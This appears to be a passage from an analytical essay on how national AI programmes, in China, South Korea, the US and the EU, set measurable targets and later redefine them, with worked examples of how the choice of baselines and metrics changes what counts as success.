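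Checking the two columns takes different kinds of evidence. Statisticians can check an industry target if they know which companies and sales to include. To check the scientific goal for 2025, somebody has to decide what counts as a major breakthrough, and summaries of the plan describe that goal differently. OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* describes it as becoming "world-leading" in some fields of AI. A country could lead in face recognition, for example, without any breakthrough in theory.

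Caixin Global noted that the industry target also lacked a baseline, because the plan gave no figure for the industry's size in 2017. The magazine relied on an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from a private firm, iiMedia Research, to calculate that the 2020 target meant roughly tenfold growth. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a three-year plan for the industry. Triolo and Kania, in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, say this plan included some concrete measures of progress, but these ran only to 2020.

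### The count for 2025

In August 2026 a research institute under the same ministry estimated that China's AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent from the year before. *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (China Daily, 2026) and *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40%* (Zhang, 2026) both reported the figure. It is three times the plan's target for 2025 and above its target for 2030. The growth rate implies that the industry was worth about 860 billion yuan in 2024, which by this count was already more than twice the 2025 target.

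But the plan set its target for the "core" AI industry, while the institute's estimate was for the "AI industry". On 2 December 2026 a ministry official, Wei Wei, told a conference in Beijing that the core industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Wei may have been applying the August estimate to the core industry. But if the whole industry had kept growing at close to 40 percent, it would have been well above 1.2 trillion yuan by then, so he may instead have been giving a newer figure for a narrower group of companies. The Xinhua report doesn't define "core" or give the period the figure covers.

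The distinction could matter a great deal, because a statistical office can change the measured size of an industry without any company selling more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's firms sell 250 billion yuan of AI software and services a year, and its phone makers sell 300 billion yuan of phones with a built-in AI assistant. If the core industry includes only software and services, the country misses a target of 400 billion. If the office also counts the phones as AI products, the total is 550 billion and the country meets the target. Counting only the part of each phone's price that pays for the assistant would give a figure in between.

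The choice between sales and value added has a similar effect. Suppose a chip maker sells 80 yuan of chips to a firm that builds them into a server and sells it for 100 yuan. The two companies' sales total 180 yuan, because the chips are counted twice. If the chip maker buys nothing from anyone else, the two firms have added only 100 yuan of value. English accounts of the 2017 plan do not make clear which measure it used. Caixin Global writes of the industry's "value" to the economy, while ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* writes of its "output".

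A wider definition can be justified. Few people in 2017 would have listed chatbots or humanoid robots as large product categories, but a count today would be useless without them. The problem arises when officials compare a figure based on the new definition with a target based on the old one. The 2025 estimate is almost eighty times iiMedia's figure for 2017. Some of that growth is certainly real, but the estimates come from two organizations, and the comparison is reliable only to the extent that their definitions match. China probably met its industry target for 2025, since even a count one third the size of the ministry institute's would come to about 400 billion yuan.

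These figures cannot show whether Chinese researchers made major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. In Xinhua's report, Wei cited 6,600 AI companies and more than 400 humanoid robot models but did not say whether the scientific goal had been met. He said the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and "underlying algorithms", which suggests that it did not consider that work finished.

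### From leadership to adoption

The State Council published its AI Plus policy on 26 August 2025. The phrase had first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, according to Huanqiu (2025), a Chinese news site. The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its numerical targets are adoption rates. According to the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

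Officials presented this as the next stage of the same effort. According to an explanation on the Digital China Summit (2025) website, mismatches between supply and demand and "last-mile" obstacles were holding back the use of AI. China's planning commission said that AI was moving from experiment to creating value, the financial news site cnyes reported. On this view, a government that has helped build an industry should now make sure that factories and hospitals benefit from it. The 2017 plan already included applications. AI Plus lists science first among its six fields, and Lin Mengxue reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's general economic plan for 2026 to 2030, also calls for AI to change how scientists do research.

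There is also evidence that adoption rates replaced the earlier measures. The 2017 plan called for major breakthroughs by the end of 2025. The new policy came out four months before that deadline, but the paragraph of goals in its Chinese text neither reports on the 2017 targets nor cancels them. It also gives no figure for the size of the industry, saying only that the "core industries of the intelligent economy" will grow rapidly. The 2017 plan set world leadership as a goal for 2030, but the new policy's goals for that year omit it. High adoption is poor evidence of leadership because a country can achieve it with technology invented elsewhere.

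The first reading is more convincing so far, because the government has added a goal that matters in its own right and the older one is not due until 2030. If officials report in 2030 on adoption and revenue but not on whether China leads in theory, the new goal will have replaced the old one. It is a bad sign that the State Council did not report on the scientific goal in 2025 before announcing new ones.

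The adoption target may also be hard to check, because the paragraph that sets it does not say what the 70 percent is a percentage of. The official English summary from China's State Council applies the rate to devices and agents, but the Chinese wording adds "and other" applications. Lin Yuchen's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025) interprets it as the adoption of AI applications across the six fields, though it is unclear what 70 percent adoption would mean in international cooperation. The newsletter Geopolitechs took it to mean that AI products would be daily necessities for more than 70 percent of people in China.

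These readings could give very different results. If the rate is the share of new phones and computers with AI features, manufacturers could meet the target largely by adding those features to every model, whether or not anyone used them. If it is the share of people who regularly use an AI agent, the government would need a survey. A rate for businesses would depend on which ones it included. If 28 of a district's 40 largest factories used AI but only 7 of its 60 smaller ones did, the rate would be 70 percent among the large factories and 35 percent among all of them.

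Wei's figures from December 2026 left the question open, a year before the end of 2027. Wei said more than 30 percent of major manufacturers were using AI, which would be less than half the target if that were the measure. Companies had also shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of the year, but Wei did not say how many devices they had shipped in total.

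## South Korea's competition for a sovereign AI model

South Korea's government also expressed its main AI target as a percentage but, unlike China's, specified what it was a percentage of. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT started a contest to build an "independent AI foundation model", a large general-purpose model that Korean companies would develop themselves. The models had to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones. Koreans call the project Dokpamo, a contraction of its Korean name.

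The ministry called for teams on 20 June 2025, and 15 consortia had applied by the deadline a month later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. On 4 August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Its statement, summarized in MLex's *South Korea picks five teams to develop world-class AI foundation models* (2025), used the name "World Best LLM project". The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months until two finalists remained in 2027.

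The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected for National AI Foundation* put the initial budget at 200 billion won, or about $150 million. The teams got access to GPUs, the chips that train AI models, money for data, and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company". SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which led two of the five teams, leased GPUs to the other three.

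### What 95 percent could mean

The aggregator Particle.news gives the fullest wording of the target. Its *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* measures the 95 percent target against the most advanced global systems "released in the past six months".

In a hypothetical example, a Korean team's model scores 45 on a reasoning test in January, which is 75 percent of the world's best score of 60. By July the team's new model scores 63, a 40 percent improvement, but a new foreign model scores 90, so the team has fallen to 70 percent of the best score. Whether the team has met its target in July depends on which model its score is compared with.

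| Rival and test | Team's score | Rival's score | Team as share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| July's best model, reasoning test | 63 | 90 | 70% |
| January's best model, reasoning test | 63 | 60 | 105% |
| July's best freely downloadable model, reasoning test | 63 | 66 | 95% |
| July's best model, Korean-language test | 76 | 80 | 95% |

The team misses the target by a wide margin in the first row and meets it in the other three. An easy test also makes the target easier to meet. If the leader answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly and the Korean model answers 94, the Korean model reaches 96 percent of the leader's score while making three times as many mistakes. The six-month window can also lower the target. If the leading company releases nothing for seven months and its rivals' newer models are weaker, the strongest model in the world no longer counts.

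A target set relative to foreign models still makes sense for this purpose. Japan's Fifth Generation project met its fixed speed target with a machine that few people had reason to buy. Korean companies can choose between Korean and foreign models, so they care how the two compare. But the ministry needed to fix the tests, the date and the rule for choosing the rival model in advance, or it could pick whichever comparison it liked.

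Ahn and Seo (2026), in *LG, SKT and Upstage Clear the Second "National AI" Hurdle*, reported that SK Telecom's second model gained an average of 32.2 percentage points over its first on 14 benchmarks. That is a large gain, but it does not show how far SK Telecom was behind the leaders, who were also improving.

### What counts as independent

When the ministry announced the five teams, it praised them for seeking to build models "from scratch", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). A company that adjusts a finished foreign model has not started from scratch, but one that uses a published design and trains every part itself probably has, since nearly everyone in the field borrows designs. It is harder to decide whether the phrase covers a company that trains most of its model but takes one component from another,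 including its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

On 15 January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud in the first round for failing its "sovereignty" requirements. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry cited the weights of the model's encoder, a component that turns input such as an image into numbers the rest of the model can use. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, although observers had expected it to drop only one team. LG AI Research came first in every category.

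How much a borrowed encoder matters depends on why South Korea wanted its own model. The ministry said it wanted to reduce technological, cultural, economic and security dependence on global models. A foreign supplier cannot easily take back weights that a company has already downloaded, so the immediate risk of losing access is small. But a company that has never trained an encoder may not know how to replace the borrowed one, which is a legitimate concern for a program meant to build Korean skills.

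The ministry's timing is harder to defend than its principle. Naver's explanation played no part in the evaluation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). A month later, the ministry was still planning to "further subdivide" the independence category for the next round, as The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call* reported. The ministry therefore detailed the rule only after the teams had submitted their first models and it had removed Naver under the general version. It is unclear whether the ministry had warned the teams beforehand that borrowed encoder weights would disqualify them. If it had, the later work only refined the rule; otherwise, the ministry set the rule when it could already see which company would fail it.

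After two teams were eliminated, the ministry opened an extra place and invited the eliminated companies to apply. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined, as did Kakao, which had failed to get into the original five. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported a widespread view in the industry that another attempt carried more risk than benefit. In February the place went to Motif Technologies, a startup that had also applied unsuccessfully in 2025. It had until the end of July to finish its model, a month longer than the others, because it had started late.

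Adding a place changed the elimination rules after the results were known, but the ministry announced the change openly, and it did not make the performance target easier to meet. The team that filled the place later scored highest on the main international benchmark.

### The second round

The ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August 2026. *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams* (Ahn, 2026) breaks the 100 points down into 40 for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgment and 25 for user evaluation. The ministry had said in February that it would keep its existing framework, so the first round probably used similar weights. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI models, and 15 came from tests by a Korean government agency. A panel of 185 members of the public, new in this round, controlled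 10 of the user points.

The table combines the index scores in Lee Gyu-lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) with the totals in Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (2026).

| Team | Score on the index | Total out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
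| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

Motif's model scored about 50 percent higher than LG's on the index, but the scoring weights made that lead small. If the ministry converted index scores to points proportionally, Motif gained only 4 points on LG. Experts and users then rated Motif lower, and it finished 3.2 points behind.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, acknowledged Motif's strong benchmark result but said its model had done less well on usability. He said the public panel had not affected who was eliminated. Some people suspected a team had tuned its model to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorization.

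Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria, but it still lost its place. Ryu had declined to break the scores down by company because he thought small differences might be misread and harm the firms. The ministry published the detailed scores on 27 August. Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry also defended the criteria as a "moving target" that had to change every six months as AI advanced, and said that all four teams had agreed to them.

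If the teams did agree to the weights before the evaluation, the ministry could not have chosen them to get a particular result, and Motif had a weak case against them. Its objection that "usability" was vague was stronger. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wanted the ministry to give companies specific usability targets and milestones, so that they could prepare and would accept the result. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed replacing the "vote on impressions" with measures such as response time and running cost. Both proposals appear in Seo's *How Should the Third Dokpamo Evaluation Work?* (2026). Lee also wanted to limit the weight of foreign indexes so that the national budget would not be optimized for a foreign leaderboard.

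That worry is reasonable, but it also counts against the original target, because aiming for 95 percent of the world's best performance requires a comparison with foreign models. The second round ranked the Korean teams against one another and based three-fifths of the points on the opinions of experts and users, so a team could win without getting any closer to the foreign leaders. The ministry removed the team that was closest to those leaders on the index.

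The ministry has also delayed the third round, which it had planned for the end of 2026, and now expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027. In early October, about six weeks after the three remaining teams advanced, officials were still discussing the criteria with them. Consulting the teams protects them from surprises but also gives them a say in how hard the evaluation will be.

### From the world's best to the best open models

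By then the ministry was rethinking the target. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". At the end of September he wrote on Facebook that Dokpamo would continue, but that its next goal should be AI that people choose to use at work, not just a few more benchmark points. He noted that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

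*Deputy Prime Minister Bae: "Dokpamo Continues"* (Seo, 2026) reports that in the same post, Bae cited a Stanford University count of "notable" AI models in 2025, in which South Korea ranked third with eight, behind the United States and China. As a measure of Dokpamo's success, the count would be a criterion chosen after the fact, and a poor one, because the program had supported its teams for only the last five months of 2025.

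The new plan has two tracks. Dokpamo will focus on models for industry and public services, and Bae told parliament on 6 October that it aimed to bring them closer to the open-weight models used globally. A separate program will try to build a frontier model, one that competes with the most capable in the world. The government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in that program, more than 20 times Dokpamo's initial budget.

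In an interview with reporters, reproduced in *Vice Minister Ryu: "Dokpamo Will Continue"* (Ahn, 2026), Ryu said that matching the richest American companies was an unrealistic aim for the second track, but that he believed Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *Dokpamo Reorganized into Frontier AI and Industrial Use*, described the same plan as raising the goal to surpassing Chinese models. Even that goal is lower than the 95 percent target unless the Chinese models are within about 5 percent of the world's best. In the invented example, the team would need 85.5 points to meet the original target but only 67 to beat the best downloadable model.

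Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University recalled in Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that Dokpamo originally aimed to develop a frontier model. Ryu insisted that the goal of an independent Korean model had not changed, and that the only questions were what level to aim for and how to spend the money. But the level was the part of the goal that anyone could check. Dokpamo has kept its name and general purpose but narrowed its goal by giving up its hardest test.

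The ministry's main explanation was that AI had advanced faster than expected, especially with Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing in 2025. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Han has a point, because a target tied to the latest foreign models already allowed for their improvement. The ministry can fairly say it misjudged the pace, but its argument about money is stronger. Companies and experts had told it that dividing GPUs among several teams would never close the gap.

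Judged by the four questions set out at the start, this change compares well with DARPA's on disclosure. The ministry lowered its own target after two rounds of results, when it already thought the old one was hard to reach but could still miss the new one. Parliament heard about the change in October, before it voted on the money. The weakest point is that Bae and Ryu, in their reported explanations for replacing the original 95 percent criterion, did not say how close any team had come to meeting it.

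### What parliament learned about the new program

Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, pressed Bae for records of how the frontier program originated. On 6 October Bae said he had proposed the program himself and discussed it with the president's office and finance officials, but that some of the minutes were not in order. By 23 October he had handed over all the formal records, though some meetings had no minutes. Finance officials objected to releasing the draft budget, so he offered to let lawmakers' offices read it instead.

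Bae also disclosed that the ministry had earlier considered giving the frontier work to Dokpamo's two winners (Seo, 2026, *Bae: Frontier AI Was Not the President's Order*). It dropped the idea because the increase from about 1,000 GPUs for each Dokpamo team to at least 10,000 in the new program might look like favoritism. It decided to hold a separate competition and to invest in the winner instead of giving it a grant.

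This was fairer to companies outside the contest, including those Dokpamo had eliminated, but it made winning Dokpamo less valuable while three teams were still competing. Ryu said the finalists might get some advantage in the new competition. He had not decided whether they would receive their remaining Dokpamo support in the form originally planned.

Parliament passed the science ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, with 9.4 trillion won for AI (Park Soo-hyung, 2026, *Science Ministry's Budget for Next Year Set at 29.7 Trillion Won*). The ministry plans to choose the recipients of the frontier money around February 2027. In October, Ryu was still asking experts what result would convince the public that the investment had been worthwhile.

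## The Genesis Mission and Europe's AI gigafactories

The United States and the European Union each have a large AI program that is too new to judge, so an evaluator can record its promises without knowing how it will turn out.

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the American program, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, leads the mission, which is supposed to speed up scientific research with AI. The mission's centerpiece is a platform that gives researchers access to government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's official text in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

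### The deadlines in the order

The order set its deadlines in days, which give the following dates.

| Deadline | Duty | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 research challenges | Probably |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computers, storage and networks | Unclear |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and AI models, and plan how to add more data securely | Unclear |
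| 22 July (240 days) | Review laboratories where AI could direct robots | Unclear |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | Probably, but on thin evidence |
| 24 November (1 year) | Report to the president | Unclear |

Zhang (2026), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, wrote that the department published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February. The first deadline, 20 days earlier, was for sending the list to the science adviser, who then had 30 days to work on a longer version with other agencies, so the publication date fits the timetable.

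Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department met four of the duties, partly because the order does not require it to publish the results. Early in 2026 Darío Gil, the mission's director, said his teams were on track to meet the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), but this was a forecast by the person responsible for meeting them.

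The department showed the platform at a conference in Washington on 22 July, 30 days early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) described a video, played after several delays and false starts, of users choosing an AI model and starting work at once, without having to buy access. One of the main achievements was a single login for all the participating institutions, which had been both an administrative and a technical problem. Some of the audience were disappointed that the demonstration was prerecorded. The director of one national laboratory looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

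The order required the department only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability, so the video probably satisfied its wording. The video is weaker evidence that the platform was already operating for one of the challenges, because viewers could not tell how much of the platform worked outside the recording. Gil had earlier promised a "minimum viable product", a software term for the simplest version people can use. That phrase is close enough to the order's wording that it does not count as narrowing the goal.

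### The promise to double scientific productivity

The order promises to "dramatically accelerate" discovery and to "multiply" the return on public research spending, but it contains no numerical target for science. The Department of Energy set one in a press release the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), undertaking to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade".

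*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) described the doubling as a goal the mission added during its first year. The press release shows that the mission had this goal from the first day, so it belongs in the baseline. The department promised the doubling, but Trump's order does not commit anyone to it.

Neither document gives a figure for current productivity or explains how to measure it. The wording of the aim has also varied. In January 2026 FedScoop described it as doubling the productivity of the American research budget. In June Gil spoke of the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). A Department of Energy press release on the first projects (2026) mentioned scientific productivity but left out "impact" when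 describing the aim. The word returned in the fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary. None of these variations redefines the aim, and they look like loose drafting, but they would let a future evaluator choose among several quite different tests.

Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers in both 2025 and 2035. Its research spending rises from $20 billion to $24 billion after inflation, its papers from 200,000 to 600,000 a year, and its important discoveries from 100 to 120.

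| Measure | 2025 | 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher | 2 | 6 | Tripled |
| Important discoveries per 1,000 researchers | 1 | 1.2 | Up 20 percent |
| Important discoveries per $1 billion | 5 | 5 | None |

The country easily doubles its productivity by the first measure and makes no progress by the third. AI makes the first measure especially doubtful because it can help people write more papers without helping them discover more. The other two measures require someone to decide which discoveries are important.

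The choice of baseline also matters. The White House's *A New Golden Age*, a report by the president's science adviser, attributes a slowdown in scientific productivity to several obstacles. If productivity were falling by 5 percent a year, in a decade it would be about 60 percent of its 2025 level. A program that doubled it compared with that trend would leave it only 20 percent above the 2025 level. Officials could call this a doubling, and that would be a correct estimate of the program's effect, but most readers of the press release would expect twice as much science for the same effort.

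An evaluator would also have to work out how much of any improvement came from Genesis. The $1.2 billion the White House requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for 2027 is about 0.1 percent of the trillion dollars Gil mentioned. Private companies lead in applying AI to research and would probably have continued to do so without the mission.

*The Genesis Mission*, a paper by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, treated the definition of research output as unresolved. They thought AI would probably speed up discovery at the national laboratories anyway, so the harder test was whether Genesis helped agencies, universities and companies work together. They suggested looking at data sharing, participation by small firms and the time it takes to reach a result. These measures are useful, and some are easier to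 check than productivity. But if the department reported only on them, it would be replacing the promise it made in 2025.

Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that the mission would define a "before and after of how we practice science and engineering", AIP reported. The department has ten years to measure the results, but each year it waits makes it harder to reconstruct how scientists and engineers worked before the mission.

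### Challenges with and without numbers

Some of the mission's 26 original challenges are more specific than its overall aim. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), the department wants to develop nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. It wants decisions about the electric grid to be 20 to 100 times faster, and the cost and reliability of electricity to improve by at least 10 percent. It also hopes to halve the time that staff in hazardous nuclear facilities spend on planning and documents. IFP's summary gives no figure for many of the other challenges, such as "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos".

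Even the numerical targets need a baseline, since reactor projects differ greatly in how long they take. The targets also mix technical results with public benefits. One of the selected projects, GridFM 2.0, is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. It could meet that target without lowering electricity bills if the main delay were in getting permission to build power lines.

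IFP wanted the department to choose fewer goals, noting that the Manhattan Project had one and Genesis had 26. It also said the department had largely drawn these goals from existing work at its laboratories. Building on existing work gives the mission a better chance of early success, but some of that success would have come without the mission.

The number of challenges has since risen to 33. This increase does not redefine the program's measure of success, because the order requires the department to review and update the list every year, and there is no evidence so far that the new challenges are easier or that the department has stopped reporting on the old ones.

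### What the mission could count after a year

On 24 November 2026, the Department of Energy published a fact sheet on the mission's first year, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*. It lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer called Lux. It also reports that a $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

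Nearly all of these are inputs, such as money, machines and people, rather than changes the work produces in the world, such as a cheaper reactor or a better material. The list is therefore not evidence of progress toward doubling anything. It would be unfair to call it evasive, because a year is too short for most outcomes and the department chose many of its projects only in July.

Inputs can also be hard to count. According to the fact sheet, 20 federal agencies are participating, but Wilkinson had reported about 15 the day before. The value of the partners' $2.5 billion depends on the prices they put on the computing and AI services they contribute.

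The order requires the department's annual report to describe "measurable scientific advances" as well as the state of the platform and its users. But the report goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget office, and the order does not require the department to publish it or send it to Congress. Congress may therefore vote on the program's funding without ever seeing the most relevant evidence.

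### What Congress has said

Congress has mostly dealt with Genesis through the budget. Early in 2026 Gil declined to give the mission's total cost, so its baseline lacks both a cost and a measure of productivity. The White House then asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the Energy Department. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the request took that money from the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's basic physics research. The House spending bill gave the new office no funding.

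House appropriators still supported the mission's goals. But they told the department to keep Genesis work in line with the original purpose of the programs that pay for it, according to *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* (Kuo, 2026). This was sensible, because using money meant for particle physics to build a general AI platform would change the purpose of the physics program even if Genesis kept its own goals. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds in this way, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

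Wilkinson reported in late November that both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft offered up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three offices, and Congress had until 11 December to agree on a budget. Gil said a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. A much smaller budget would be a fair reason to lower the mission's goal, but the department has not done so. In its November fact sheet, it repeated the promise to double productivity.

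A bill to give the executive order the force of law was introduced in the House on 2 December 2025, and AIP's *GENESIS Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. No audit of the mission appears to have been published yet. An auditor could already check the duties with deadlines, but would have to define the doubling before checking it.

### Europe's gigafactories

Europe's program has goals that are easier to count than the Genesis Mission's. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced at a summit in Paris that the EU would help finance four "AI gigafactories", computing centers for European companies and scientists to train very large AI models. Each would have about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, roughly four times as many as the centers the EU was then setting up. She proposed a €20 billion fund in which the EU would take on some of the risk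 to attract private investors.

In April 2025 the Commission raised the number of sites to up to five but kept the total at €20 billion. On 13 November 2026, according to Xinhua, von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven sites for about €30 billion.

| | February 2025 | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned sites | 4 | Up to 5 | 7 |
| Total | €20 billion | €20 billion | About €30 billion |
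| Average per site | €5 billion | €4 billion | About €4.3 billion |

Average funding per site has stayed in the same range, so the Commission does not seem to have reached seven by splitting the original money among more sites. The comparison is rough because the totals may not cover the same costs or the same mix of public and private money.

The number of chips matters more than the number of sites. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000, compared with 400,000 in the first plan. If the average fell to 50,000, the total would be 350,000, fewer than in the first plan despite the extra sites. At €4.3 billion a site, 100,000 chips would leave about €43,000 for each chip and its share of the building, cooling and network. If that were too little, the Commission would have to find more money, accept smaller sites or build fewer of them.

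So far the planned number of sites has gone up, which makes the target harder to meet if the sites stay the same size. Nobody can yet show that the Commission has narrowed the target. The Commission had planned to open the formal competition for sites in the last quarter of 2025 but delayed it into 2026. That delay is small for projects of this size, but it matters because a computing center full of the latest chips loses value quickly if it opens late.

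### Counting facilities and showing what they achieve

A target for inputs has advantages because officials control how many sites they finance and anyone can check whether a building exists. But its usefulness depends on someone having correctly identified what is in short supply. If European companies have good ideas for large AI models and cannot get enough chips, more chips are a reasonable first goal. If too few companies want to train such models, or if they lack customers and staff, the gigafactories will not solve the problem.

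Suppose a site opens on time with all 100,000 chips. On average 60,000 are busy, and American companies rent half of those. European users have the other 30,000, but 20,000 of these are doing work that the users would otherwise have done at a commercial data center. The site has met its input target, yet only 10,000 chips are doing European work that would not have happened without it. That work might still be worth the money if it led to an important model or a successful company, but nobody could tell whether it did from the number of chips.

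China's early Dawning computers worked well but found too few users, which was the same problem on a much smaller scale. Given the promise made in Paris, an obvious test of the gigafactories is whether Europeans train very large models there that they could not have trained elsewhere. An evaluator would also have to ask whether anyone uses those models. The gigafactories don't need to meet these tests on opening day, but if the Commission reports only sites, chips and euros several years later, it will have replaced their original purpose with a measure of what was built and spent.

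### A Manhattan Project for general intelligence

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much more ambitious goal. The first recommendation in its annual report was a Manhattan Project-style program to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission also wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give the project high priority for supplies.

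It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is stricter, because a system that exactly matched the best human mathematician would meet the first in mathematics but not the second. The first also doesn't specify whether "human capabilities" means those of a typical adult or of the best specialist.

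The word "every" causes a bigger problem, because no number of successful tests could prove that a system was AGI. There would always be another task to try, and a single task at which some person did better would show that the system was not AGI.

Sampling would help, up to a point. If a system beat the best people at 300 tasks picked at random from a long list, an evaluator could be about 95 percent confident that it would fail at fewer than 1 percent of the tasks on the list. A system that failed at even 1 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But the commission supplied no list. Whoever wrote one would decide how hard the goal was, for example by including or leaving out year-long tasks such as running a laboratory. The evaluator would also need rules for how much time, money and computing the system could use.

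The definition could therefore guide research, but an evaluator could not apply it as written. The original Manhattan Project had a much clearer test, which was whether the bomb exploded. An AGI program with no agreed test would probably report what it could count, such as contracts and chips, or let its managers choose the test tasks once they knew what their system could do.

Congress has apparently not set up a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI, so there is no approved criterion for anyone to redefine. Trump's order also compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but it concerns the use of AI in science and does not mention AGI, so Genesis is not a smaller version of that program.

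The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), published in October, used the more ambitious term "Super Intelligence" for what the order had called AI. The department's November fact sheet applied the term even to the tools that will simulate the electric grid. The mission's stated aim did not change, and a grid simulator can be useful without surpassing the best human minds at every task. But anyone who later reads that the United States put "Super Intelligence" to work in 2026 will need to know what the department meant by it.

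## What the programs have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine programs. China has two rows because its 1986 computing theme and its 2017 plan had different goals.

| Program | Original criterion | Criterion at the end or now | Form of change | When and by whom | Funder told? | Original still reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence, shown in three military systems | High performance computing | Substitution, quiet ending | 1987–1991, DARPA's managers, after poor results in AI | No | No |
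| Fifth Generation | Computers people can talk to, on a fast inference machine | Parallel inference | Narrowing | From 1984, ICOT's managers, partly before results | Yes, in stages | Speed fully, the rest in part |
| Alvey | Products that sell against foreign competition | Collaboration, in the argument over a successor | Substitution | By 1990, the successor's director, after weak sales | No announcement | Yes, by Alvey's own director |
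| Human Brain Project | Pave the way to simulating the human brain | Shared research infrastructure | Narrowing | 2015–2016, the board, after a revolt by outside scientists | Yes | Mentioned but not scored |
| China's theme 306 | Intelligent computers | General-purpose parallel computers | Substitution | By early 1992, an expert group, before results | Yes | No |
| China's 2017 plan | Industry size, scientific breakthroughs, world leadership | Adoption rates as well | Added goals, possible substitution | August 2025, the State Council, four months before a deadline | The funder made the change | Industry size only |
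| South Korea's Dokpamo | 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models | Close to the best downloadable models | Narrowing | Autumn 2026, the science ministry, after two rounds | Yes, before the budget vote | No |
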